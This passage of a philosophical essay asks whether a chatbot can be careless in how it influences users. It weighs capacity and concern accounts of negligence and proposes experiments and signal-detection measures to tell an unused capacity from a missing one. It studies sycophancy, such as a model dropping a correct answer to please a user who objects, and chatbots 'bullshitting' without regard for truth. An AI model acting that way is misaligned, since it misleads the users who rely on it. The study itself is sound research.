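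The same chapter also helps the capacity reading, because Klenk separates manipulating someone from being manipulated. He holds that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's beliefs would have the same fault even if Iago had been an android. So a person can be manipulated through a technology that has no agency. Similarly, the old health assistant's user may have been manipulated even if the assistant was not careless, and we could warn people about that without finding out what the assistant was able to do. This removes much of the capacity reading's apparent drawback. However, Klenk's account requires an injustice, and it is not obvious what the injustice was if the makers did everything anyone could reasonably expect.

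### Caring too little

The concern reading goes back to P. F. Strawson's idea that resentment responds to the ill will or indifference that people show us. Having your hand stepped on hurts just as much when it is an accident, but you resent it more if the person didn't care that your hand was there. Nomy Arpaly has defended this approach more recently. On the version Greenberg takes from her, people are blameworthy for what they do only if it shows ill will or insufficient good will, meaning too little concern for things that matter, such as other people's interests.

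What people forget or fail to notice often depends on what they care about, so this view can apply to negligence even though people who forget something don't decide to neglect it. Greenberg asks readers to recall times when they forgot an appointment with someone they didn't really want to see, or didn't notice they were embarrassing their partner because they were too busy entertaining the guests.

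Greenberg reaches the concern reading through an objection to Hart by the legal theorist Andrew Simester. Simester agrees with Hart that people are not to blame if they lacked the relevant capacities. But he thinks having those capacities is not enough to make them blameworthy. Even if we know that a defendant had the ability and opportunity to avoid the harm, we don't know why he failed to, so we don't know whether the failure reflects badly on him.

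Marcia Baron has defended Hart against this objection. She points out that we ordinarily take people who do wrong to be culpable unless they have an excuse, so it isn't clear why anything more is needed. If something more is needed, the defendant's failure to take elementary precautions that he could and should have taken seems to provide it.

Greenberg doubts that the disagreement can be resolved in such abstract terms, so he turns to cases. In *State v Williams*, an American court convicted two Native American parents of manslaughter after their baby died from an infected tooth. They thought he had a toothache, and they hesitated to see a doctor because they feared that the authorities would take him away, a fear that probably had some basis at the time. They had recognised illness and sought medical care for him before, so they seem to have had the capacity to see the danger. Greenberg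 still thinks that their failure doesn't reflect badly on them. He suggests that it came from wishful thinking, which was tragic but completely understandable.

Greenberg compares the Williamses with Sam and Tiffany, an imaginary couple from the legal scholar Stephen Garvey. Sam and Tiffany are rich and well educated, and their child is also dangerously ill. They have some inkling of it, but they are so busy planning "the party of the decade" that they never quite come to believe it, and the child dies. We can imagine that their self-absorption made the danger as hard for them to see as it was for the Williamses. If so, neither their capacities nor the difficulty of using those capacities explains why Sam and Tiffany seem so much worse. Greenberg thinks they seem worse because they didn't care enough about their child.

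He therefore proposes that someone is to blame if and only if two conditions hold. First, what she did must result from how her powers to respond to reasons worked or malfunctioned, within what she can securely do. Second, the way those powers worked or malfunctioned must show ill will or too little good will.

Greenberg keeps the capacity condition because a lack of concern doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Robert Harris killed two teenagers on a whim and joked about it afterwards, so he had no concern for them. But Greenberg, following the philosopher Gary Watson, notes that we become much less ready to blame Harris when we learn about the horrific abuse he suffered as a child and consider what it must have done to him. Greenberg also mentions a man who acted on terrible desires only because someone had drugged him.

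These arguments are about blame. If we apply the concern reading to influence, we have to say what the influencer should care about. Klenk's definition can cover parents who coax a toddler into a coat. On the concern reading, they are careless only if they care too little about showing the child the reason, and they may not owe much of an explanation to a toddler who can't follow it. The reading therefore needs a standard for how much concern is enough, which is hard to reconcile with Klenk's definition because that definition is supposed to be morally neutral.

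### What a capacity theorist can answer

Defenders of the capacity reading can say that the Williamses lacked a fair opportunity to use their capacities. Greenberg expects this answer and objects, first, that an opportunity is something outside a person, so it can't explain why missing it reflects badly on her. Second, unless we can tell which opportunities are fair without first deciding who is to blame, calling an opportunity unfair just repeats our judgement that the person isn't to blame.

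The second complaint has a partial answer. Sam and Tiffany could have removed their difficulty by taking their minds off the party for five minutes. The Williamses couldn't have done anything comparable, because they had no control over whether the authorities took children away. So two people can find it equally hard to notice something even if only one of them had an easy way to reduce the difficulty. This answer doesn't depend on how much anyone cared, although a lack of concern may well explain why Sam and Tiffany didn't take the easy way.

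The defender can also distinguish blame from carelessness. Greenberg discusses a case from the philosopher George Sher, in which a mother leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She has often done this without trouble. This time, a long dispute at the school makes her forget the dog, which passes out from the heat. Greenberg doesn't think she is to blame, because she forgot the dog for reasons unrelated to how much she cared about it. Even if he is right, she might reasonably call what she did careless. If so, people who care enough can still be careless, and the concern reading is too narrow.

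Greenberg keeps the capacity as a necessary condition. If he is right, the capacity reading is incomplete, but a system without the capacity still can't be to blame for neglecting to use it.

### Bullshit and chatbots

Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar intends to communicate something false, but a bullshitter doesn't care about the truth. For example, a student who writes two pages about a novel he hasn't read is bullshitting even if he gets several things right.

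In 2024, Klenk argued that generative AI systems fit this description. He linked this to the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce patterns from their training text without understanding it.

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the parrot argument. Predicting the next word of a physics textbook is easier with some internal model of physics, so training a network to predict text could select for representing the world. They describe an experiment in which other researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers could work out from the network's internal activity alone whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. They had also left one of the four possible openings out of the training data, and the model played equally well in games that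 began with it.

Even if models were shown to represent the world, they could still be bullshitters. Frankfurt's bullshitter can usually tell what is true but decides what to say on other grounds. If models can also tell what is true, they resemble him more closely than a parrot does. A parrot doesn't care about truth either, but only because it is incapable of caring about it.

So people who disagree about whether chatbots bullshit may really disagree about what "not caring" requires. On a functional view, a statement is bullshit if its truth does not help explain why the system produced it. This might vary between topics in the same model. Training that rewards correct mathematical answers makes truth part of the explanation for what the model writes about mathematics, while training on approval may not do the same for what it writes about a user's poems. Researchers can measure how much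 a model's statements depend on what is true. On a view like Strawson's, however, that measurement isn't enough to show that a model bullshits, because the model must also be something that can care.

### What a model could care about

A concern is at least something like a lasting desire, so it helps to ask whether language models have desires. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two theories of beliefs and desires. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, and its desires are the goals its actions promote. According to representationalism, it also needs internal states that represent things and play the right part in producing its behaviour.

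Some of the evidence favours the view that language models have desires. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the second role. More recent models can work on a large programming task for a long time, making a plan, testing the results and trying again when something fails, and it is natural to describe them as wanting to finish the task.

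But the user gave the models their task, and in the systems that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, each session starts afresh. The models' behaviour also has several sources, including the original training text, later training and the user's instructions, with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently. They reply that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the changes in behaviour. They conclude that the question is open.

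A stable goal of pleasing the user would matter a great deal for the concern reading. It would explain why a model apologises to a user who objects without giving a reason. We could then say that the model cared about the user's approval and too little about whether he saw the reasons. But a set of unrelated habits could produce the same apology. To tell these explanations apart, we could make apologies stop pleasing the user and see whether the model tries to please him another way.

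*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) provides some evidence against such goals. It reports a gap between language models' preferences and their behaviour that was consistent across a range of recent models. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models, and they accept that models might pursue preferences in settings they didn't try. Their conclusion also covers only preference-seeking that nobody trained into the models, so a goal that came from training on approval could be an exception.

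Finding that a model has a goal would not show that it has a concern. *Justice After Identity* (2026) remarks that "objectives are not necessarily interests". Ordinary chatbots own nothing, support no family and lose no status whatever anyone decides, although this might change for systems with lasting memory and long-term aims. Functions don't establish concerns either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even if a model's words can refer to things because of the function they perform, as one theory holds, this doesn't justify ascribing mental properties to the model.

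If models have no concerns at all, it isn't clear what the concern reading implies about them. It seems better to say that only something able to care can care too little, since otherwise anything without concerns, such as the sea, would count as careless about everything. The concern reading then also depends on a capacity, though it is the capacity to care rather than the capacity to respond to reasons. An investigator who accepted Greenberg's combined view would have to find both an unused capacity to respond to reasons and a lack of concern.

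| Reading | What one would have to find in the model | What would show that it was not careless |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Training, or the model's own planning, selected this way of influencing the user for its effect, and revealing reasons played no part in the selection | Revealing reasons helps to explain why the model used this means |
| Capacity | The model could reliably recognise what would show the user her reasons, had a fair opportunity to let this guide its message, and did not | The model could not recognise this, or could do so only now and then |
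| Concern | The model has something that works as a lasting concern, and its choice of message shows too little concern for whether the user sees her reasons | The model cannot care about anything, or it cared enough and made a slip |

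## How to tell an unused capacity from a missing one

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 17 × 24 and it correctly answers 408. The user objects that 17 is odd, so the product must be odd. The chatbot apologises and changes its answer to 407. On the capacity reading, the chatbot was careless only if it could tell that the objection was bad, and a single exchange doesn't show whether it could.

The same difficulty arises with people. The philosopher Gary Watson described a woman who has another drink although she thinks she shouldn't. Most people would say that she could have resisted if she is weak-willed, but not if she has a compulsion. She does the same thing in both cases, and Watson doubted that they differ in what she could have done at that moment. Smith (2004), in *Rational Capacities*, tried to show that they do differ in this way.

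### General and specific abilities

A woman who speaks French but has no other French speakers around her can hold a conversation in French in one sense but not in another. Greenberg (2024), in *Could've known better*, uses this example to separate a general ability, which a person has across a range of circumstances, from a specific ability to do the thing in her actual circumstances. A person can lack the specific ability because she has no opportunity, like a tennis player who is nowhere near a court, or because something interferes. In an example of interference from the philosopher Ann Whittle, Sally can sing but freezes whenever her aunt is present. Greenberg thinks it is fair to blame people only for failing to do what they had the specific ability to do.

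A chatbot might be able to find the flaw in the user's objection if it has room to write out its working, but its operator may have limited it to one-line replies. It would then have the general ability, but it would be misleading to say it could have found the flaw in this conversation.

### What "could have known" means

Some philosophers argue that it is never fair to blame people for risks they didn't notice. Greenberg reconstructs a tempting version of the argument:

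1. It is unfair to blame someone for not taking precautions if he couldn't have taken them.
2. Taking precautions against a risk requires being aware of it.
3. So someone who was unaware of a risk couldn't have taken precautions against it.
4. So it is unfair to blame him.

The third step can mean that nobody can take precautions against a risk while unaware of it, which is true but doesn't excuse anyone. It can also mean that a person who is unaware of a risk has lost the ability to take precautions. The argument needs this second meaning, which is false whenever the person can still become aware of the risk. In Greenberg's example, you are too engrossed in television to realise that dinner is burning. You could have worked out what the smell from the kitchen meant, so you could have saved the pan. He adds that nobody can take precautions while deliberately not taking them either, and that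 this obviously doesn't excuse leaving them out on purpose.

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan invite readers to try thinking of something they should be thinking of but aren't. Greenberg sees the same ambiguity here, but Alexander and Ferzan could reply that by the time the person acts, it really is too late. Greenberg answers with the example of a friend who decides not to leave home in time for a concert and, when the person waiting for him phones, says that he can't make it. The friend is right, but he was able to make it before he decided not to leave on time, so Greenberg thinks we should consider what a person was able to do over a relevant stretch of time before the failure.

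Similarly, a chatbot that was almost certain to apologise may still have been able to recognise the bad objection. A network computes the same probabilities when given the same text, but that holds fixed everything that led to the apology, so it doesn't show that the chatbot lacked the ability. Whether a model could have done otherwise also depends on the stretch of time considered, because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The apology may be unavoidable by the time such a model reaches the word "sorry", even though the model could still have examined the objection several paragraphs earlier.

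### Smith's test

If we don't hold everything fixed, we need to know what to vary. Smith's answer starts with a man called John. *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (Hieronymi 2007) describes his case in detail. During a philosophical argument, someone asks John a crucial question. He thinks hard but can't find the answer. In one version, the answer comes to him on the drive home, and he thinks "Oh dear! Of course!" Smith calls him Blanking John. In another version, he has to read some papers that evening to find it, and Smith calls him Ignorant John. It seems that Blanking John could have answered at the time and Ignorant John couldn't.

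Perhaps this is because Blanking John would have needed a smaller change than Ignorant John to answer. But suppose he blanked because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain. Removing the scientist might be a bigger change than removing Ignorant John's ignorance. We could ignore the scientist and compare only the relevant properties of their brains, but a minute change in Ignorant John's brain might have made him like Fluky John, to whom the answer occurs in a freak flash that baffles him. It would be odd to conclude from this that Ignorant John was able to answer.

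Smith infers that a single possible success proves very little. John has the capacity only if he would have found the answer in a whole range of similar cases, such as if his opponent had worded her question differently, asked a slightly different one, or asked at another time. Smith also requires a common underlying structure to explain these successes. If a separate part of John's brain produced each answer in response to one exact wording, he would have something more like a list of answers than a capacity.

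We have to imagine these variations for John, because we can ask him a question for the first time only once. With a language model, researchers can send the same objection in a hundred new conversations, then reword it or change the numbers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats capability as a stable pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items. It warns against concluding from one failed item that a capability is missing, because the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring program may have misread the answer.

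Hieronymi accepts that Smith may have found the right difference between the two Johns, but she doubts that it matters for blame. Even if the structure of her cardiovascular system meant that she would not have had a heart attack in most similar situations, it wouldn't follow that the one she had was up to her. Likewise, Blanking John had no way to make the answer come. She also points out that we may hold a one-off lapse against someone less than a stable fault, although Smith's test would excuse the stable fault and not the lapse.

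These are good reasons not to use Smith's test on its own to decide whom to blame. They don't count against using it to find out whether a capacity exists, which is the first thing to establish on the capacity reading. Blanking John passes the test but wasn't careless, since he thought the question through carefully, so passing isn't enough to make someone careless either.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

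The chatbot might fail at two different points. It might not recognise that the objection is bad, or it might recognise this but give the same answer anyway. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the ability to recognise what reasons there are "receptivity" and the ability to act on those reasons "reactivity".

They don't require either to be perfect. If responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason, nobody would be responsible for giving in to temptation. But it would be too lenient to require only some response to some reason, because even a very disturbed person may respond to a few bizarre ones. Their intermediate standard, moderate reasons-responsiveness, applies to the process that actually led to the action, which they call the mechanism. It has to be

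- regularly receptive, meaning that the person would recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand; and
- at least weakly reactive, meaning that in at least one possible situation with sufficient reason to act differently, the person would act on that reason.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, explain why the pattern of reasons a person recognizes matters. If Eric regards a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but not a price of $1,001 or $5,000, he doesn't seem to have grasped what is wrong with paying $1,000.

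Coates and Swenson illustrate reactivity with Marcia, who promised to fetch a friend from the airport but was depressed and couldn't get herself off the couch. She knew she had good reason to go. She would have got up if her apartment had caught fire, or for a million dollars, so even her depressed reasoning was weakly reactive. They conclude that she is responsible, though less so than Thomas, who stayed at home to watch a favourite film. They think the degree of responsibility depends partly on how different the situation would have to be before the person acted on a sufficient reason.

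Fischer and Ravizza set such a low bar for reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to others. Many philosophers disagree. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) reports that Alfred Mele finds the weak condition inadequate. A man whose fear of open spaces keeps him indoors might run out of a burning house, but this doesn't show that he could go out to visit a friend. Michael McKenna suggests requiring more than one situation in which the person reacts. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues from psychopathy that receptivity and reactivity each consist of at least two systems, so a person might react to some kinds of reasons and not to others.

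Weak reactivity is an even less useful standard for language models, because a model that picks tokens by random sampling will produce almost any reply eventually. A chatbot that resists one bad objection in a thousand may do so by chance. A reasonable standard would therefore require a pattern in what the model does as well as in what it recognises.

The emphasis on the actual mechanism is still worth keeping, because a test that lets a model reason for ten pages may examine a different process from the one that produced its immediate apology to the user.

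### What it is for a model to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply work on human abilities to machine learning. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Getting one vase right may be luck, so he has to succeed reliably to show that he has the ability. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have it. Even reliable success may not show the ability, because he might have memorised these particular vases, or be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be battered.

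BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Researchers found that rules of thumb explained most of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did much worse on examples where these rules gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if and only if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This doesn't assume that the model has a will. One way to check whether a model is trying to add is to change the input. If it answers 57 to 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that answers 57 because the user told it to give that answer to every question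 would fail this check.

The check resembles the definition of tracking reasons, which also requires an answer to change with some things and not with others. But Harding and Sharadin use the check to decide which outputs count as attempts, and they discard the rest before calculating how often the model succeeds. If a model apologizes sycophantically, to please the user, the apology isn't a failed attempt to assess his objection, so it isn't evidence that the model can't assess objections. However, if the model hardly ever tries to assess objections, there will be few attempts to judge it by, and Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims in that situation.

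They also concede that changing inputs can't separate two abilities that always lead to the same behaviour. Researchers may then have to look inside the model.

### Prompting and retraining

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, the values that developers set in training. They treat the prompt as one of the conditions in which the model works, like the lighting in Kevin's room. On their view, if a better prompt brings out an ability, the model already had it.

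When a prompt improves a model's performance, the model plausibly had the capacity already if the prompt is just a reminder, such as "check whether the objection gives a reason", but not if the prompt tells it the answer, such as that the next objection is invalid. A prompt with several worked examples falls in between, since the model may learn a method from them that it didn't have.

Even a good reminder may reveal only a general ability. The user who brought up odd numbers didn't include a reminder, and he couldn't see or change any hidden instructions from the operator. Harding and Sharadin therefore also recognise "deployment-specific" abilities, which a model has under the conditions of its actual use. Anyone claiming that the chatbot could have kept its answer in that conversation would have to test it with the operator's instructions in place and with the kinds of messages users send.

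Retraining changes the parameters, so on this way of counting, it produces a different model. That seems right when the training teaches something new. Ignorant John could answer the question after reading the papers, but he couldn't have answered it that afternoon. But it seems too strict to count every small adjustment this way, because retraining may also let a model use what it already had. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied language models that judged whether an AI had written a text, given a prompt that included the share of texts that came from AI. In five of six model families, the models gave this information too little weight before their later training and too much weight after it. The training changed how they used information they had already been getting.

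The earlier model's behaviour can help distinguish these cases. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model with its current parameters solves a problem within a given computing budget. Success is practically impossible below a threshold very close to zero and reliable above a higher one. If the old chatbot practically never spotted a bad objection under any fair prompt, the retrained model's success is no evidence that the old one could have done so. If the old chatbot spotted one in three, retraining may have strengthened an ability it already had, though perhaps not one reliable enough to make its failures careless.

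A capacity that appears only after retraining should not count as present before, unless there is separate evidence that the earlier model had it. According to Hieronymi, Watson holds that a person can be responsible for a lapse she couldn't have avoided at the time, provided that she could and should have developed more self-control. But a chatbot can't arrange its own further training, so if it should have had more, that is a criticism of its developers.

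### Sensitivity and bias

Researchers can partly test whether a capacity is unused or missing by sending a model many sound and invalid objections and comparing how often it changes its answer after each kind. The rate for invalid objections isn't enough by itself, because a model with a low rate may never change its answer at all, and a model with a high rate may still be able to tell the two kinds apart.

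Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two issues. Imagine that every objection makes a stronger or weaker impression on the model, and that the model changes its answer whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. Sound objections may tend to make stronger impressions than invalid ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of how much the impressions vary. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

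d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to change its answer, and a negative c means that it changes readily. Three invented models show how the measures come apart:

| Model | H (changes after sound objections) | F (changes after invalid objections) | d′ | c |
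|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.76 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.80 | −1.43 |

C separates sound from invalid objections almost as well as B, but its threshold for changing its answer is very low, so it changes its answer after most invalid objections, as A does. Anyone who counted only wrongful apologies would therefore group C with A. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, C would change its answer after 82 per cent of sound objections and 18 per cent of invalid ones.

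Small errors in rates this extreme change d′ a lot. If C's true H were 0.97 instead of 0.99, its d′ would be only 1.36, and a hundred trials can't reliably distinguish those two rates. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make d′ infinite. To prevent this, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds half a case to the count and one to the total, which turns 50 out of 50 into 0.99. The formulas also assume that the impressions from sound and invalid objections follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of a language model.

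The threshold depends partly on what the model is told. When *Represented but misread* raised the stated share of AI-written texts from 20 to 80 per cent, the threshold moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed roughly the same. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. If objections work similarly, telling a chatbot that its users are usually right could make it apologise far more often without making it worse at distinguishing good objections from bad ones.

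A low d′ could mean that Model A cannot recognise invalid objections, or that it recognises them and changes its answer anyway. Researchers could show it the same objections in new conversations and ask which are sound. Suppose it classifies 80 per cent of the sound objections, and 15 per cent of the invalid ones, as sound. Its judgements would then have a d′ of 1.88, compared with 0.17 for its changes of answer. A gap like this would be good evidence of an unused capacity, at least a general one. If both values were low, the capacity would more likely be missing.

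### The model that only rechecks its work

A high d′ can mislead too. Most experiments pair sound objections with wrong answers and invalid objections with right ones. A model could therefore score well by redoing the problem after each objection, without reading the objection itself.

Suppose such a model gets the right answer on 90 per cent of its second attempts, and repeats its first mistake whenever both attempts are wrong. It then changes 90 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. With H at 0.90 and F at 0.10, its d′ is 2.56, which is higher than that of any model in the table. It does respond to reasons in a sense, because the numbers in a sum are reasons for the answer. But it doesn't respond to the user's argument, and it would have done the same if he had typed nonsense.

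Experimenters can't solve this by sending sound objections to right answers, because nobody can give a sound proof that 17 × 24 isn't 408. They can add controls instead. Suppose the chatbot has wrongly answered 406. The experiment should then include:

- Better and worse arguments for the same conclusion. One user points out that 10 × 24 is 240 and 7 × 24 is 168, which makes 408. Another says it must be 408 because an odd number times an even number always ends in 8. The arguments should be similar in length and tone.
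- A bare assertion. The user says only that the answer is 408. Any change shows the effect of disagreement, or of seeing another answer, without an argument.
- A plain repeat of the question. The user asks for 17 × 24 again and doesn't object. This shows how often the model would have changed its answer just by trying again.
- A varied source. The same argument comes from a student, a professor or another program. Who gives a complete proof makes no difference to whether it is sound, though an expert's word can be a real reason when the argument depends on facts that the model can't check.

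The model that only rechecks its work would correct itself equally often after the good argument, the bad one and the repeated question. Its d′, computed from its responses to the good and bad arguments for 408, would be zero.

A very capable model might also get a zero on this comparison, for a better reason. It can easily do the sum, so it should correct 406 even if the user's argument for 408 is terrible. To find out whether a model follows arguments, experimenters also need questions it can't settle by itself, where the quality of the argument can affect what it should answer.

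## Whether models can tell strong arguments from weak ones

A model can't settle many philosophical questions by itself, but people who disagree about the answers can still agree about which arguments are good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 442 texts that each defend a position, on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and 951 critiques of those texts. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 for overall quality and on six narrower scales, including how central the attacked point is, how successfully the critique attacks it, and how much of the critique is correct.

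When a model rates the same critiques, no user is pressing it to agree, so its ratings are evidence about receptivity, the ability to recognise what reasons there are.

### Rating critiques

Many philosophers hold that premises describing how things are can never establish what anyone ought to do. One text in the dataset contains this purported refutation: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

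One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks morality is nonsense could accept it. Three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which attacks the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is already a moral claim.

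Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the bad critique 0.9. In its written reasoning, it noted that the first premise describes a belief, but it still concluded that the premise brought in an "ought" and called this a well-known fallacy. The objection resembles one that is often correct, so the model may have responded to its familiarity. Cooper and colleagues consider the mistake fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Prompts with worked examples led models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes. This suggests the models sometimes had an ability they weren't using, although worked examples can also teach a method.

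Cooper and colleagues ranked the models by checking whether each one put pairs of critiques of the same text in the same order as Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques. A mistake counted for more if Cooper's ratings of the two critiques were far apart. Random guessing had an error of 0.173. GPT-5 did best with 0.080, followed closely by o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.1, while the much older GPT-3.5 had an error of 0.158. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, even though training on human approval could have made later models too agreeable to be good critics.

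Letting the models reason at length beforehand made little difference. It lowered Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

Humans still agreed with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with them. On 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, a weighted measure of the gap between their ratings averaged 0.139, compared with 0.208 between GPT-5 and Cooper. The two researchers work together and may share views about what makes a good argument. But the raters also agreed closely about a critique's strength when they held opposite views about its conclusion, which suggests that their ratings reflect more than shared opinions.

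Stronger models have since appeared, and *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports their scores on a larger version of the dataset, called LMCA, which has 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts disagree enough that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In August 2026, the best models were still well below that, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that scores would start approaching it in about a year. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index, and the rest tests decision theory and whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6, compared with an estimated achievable maximum of 91.

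It is less clear what the models are responding to. In the 2025 dataset, the critiques that models wrote were disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote were almost always strong. A model could therefore do well by recognising the researchers' style, which Cooper and colleagues suspect wouldn't be very difficult. They made it somewhat harder by adding critiques that the best model judges disagreed about or had wrongly praised. A better control would present the same argument in several styles and pair good and bad arguments of the same length.

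### Length and familiar conclusions

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether models prefer longer answers or better ones. It padded some answers with filler and cut others short, so that the longer version was more complete only in the second case. A model that judges by quality should therefore choose the longer version only in that case, while one that favours length would choose it in both. Three of the five models tested favoured the padded answers, though they usually recognised the more complete ones too. A Claude model slightly preferred the answers without padding and picked the complete version 96 per cent of the time.

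*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in any of 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for chatbots. It used only one set of instructions and one way of measuring the preference, and warns against generalising. Both papers concern answers to ordinary requests, so models might still overrate long philosophical arguments.

People tend to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable. An example is the argument that all oaks are plants, some plants are poisonous, and so some oaks are poisonous. The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow, since the poisonous plants could all be something else. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which language models made the same mistake. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal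 and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did better when logic and common sense agreed. The models were still generally good at formal structure, so they were responding partly to validity and partly to whether the conclusion sounded right.

These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. But they show that a good test has to include valid arguments for conclusions that sound false and invalid arguments for conclusions that sound true.

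### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do this. Each run started with a simple definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the two steps were repeated. In the main version, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts, with six runs of ten rounds for each of 20 concepts.

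An early counterexample described a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Five human raters and Opus 4.5 all accepted it, because poker is still a game. The counterexamples soon got worse. Opus 4.5, which also served as the judge, rated 69 per cent valid in the first round, 42–50 per cent in the next two, and 17–30 per cent in the last five.

This decline doesn't show that the model's judgement got worse, since the first definitions had obvious flaws and the later ones had fewer. The instructions also asked for a counterexample every time, whether or not a good one was left. Philosophers might do no better under those rules, and Drucker and Mahowald had no humans play for comparison.

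The study's more direct evidence about receptivity comes from 60 counterexamples that both humans and Opus 4.5 judged. The humans, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, accepted 32 per cent on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60 per cent. Individual human verdicts differed from the model's in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those the model accepted a counterexample the human had rejected.

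If we treat each human verdict as correct, these figures imply that Opus 4.5 accepted about 88 per cent of the valid counterexamples and 47 per cent of the invalid ones. That makes its sensitivity (d′) about 1.2 and its bias (c) about −0.5, so the model could tell the two kinds apart reasonably well but was too ready to accept either. The true d′ is probably somewhat higher, because the human verdicts are unreliable. The raters agreed with one another only modestly, and the model agreed with their majority verdict at least as well as any two of them agreed with each other.

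One disputed counterexample was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five humans said this was not a game. Opus 4.5 firmly classified it as one, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists. Drucker and Mahowald observe that the humans more often gave a short intuitive verdict, such as "seems totally fine".

In a longer version with 50 rounds, three models took turns at random, and the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5 rated them slightly more accurate after two rounds, but not after that. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may mistake length for quality, though they didn't test this. The instructions may also be partly responsible, because they required the model to revise the definition even when the counterexample was bad.

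### Arguments that win

On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of replies from the same discussion, one with a delta and one without, and asked which had succeeded. When given both replies together, the models tended to choose the second regardless of its content.

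Labruna and colleagues therefore had the models score each reply separately. Without the original post, the models picked the winner 54–57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. With the post, they reached 59–62 per cent. The best method, which added a small trained classifier, reached 61–65 per cent. These were older models, and the most capable was OpenAI's o3.

These low scores are not good evidence that models can't recognise strong arguments, because a delta only shows that a reply changed someone's mind. People may give up an opinion about immigration because of a bad statistic, or because the person who corrected them was unusually polite. They may also ignore an excellent argument because it offends them.

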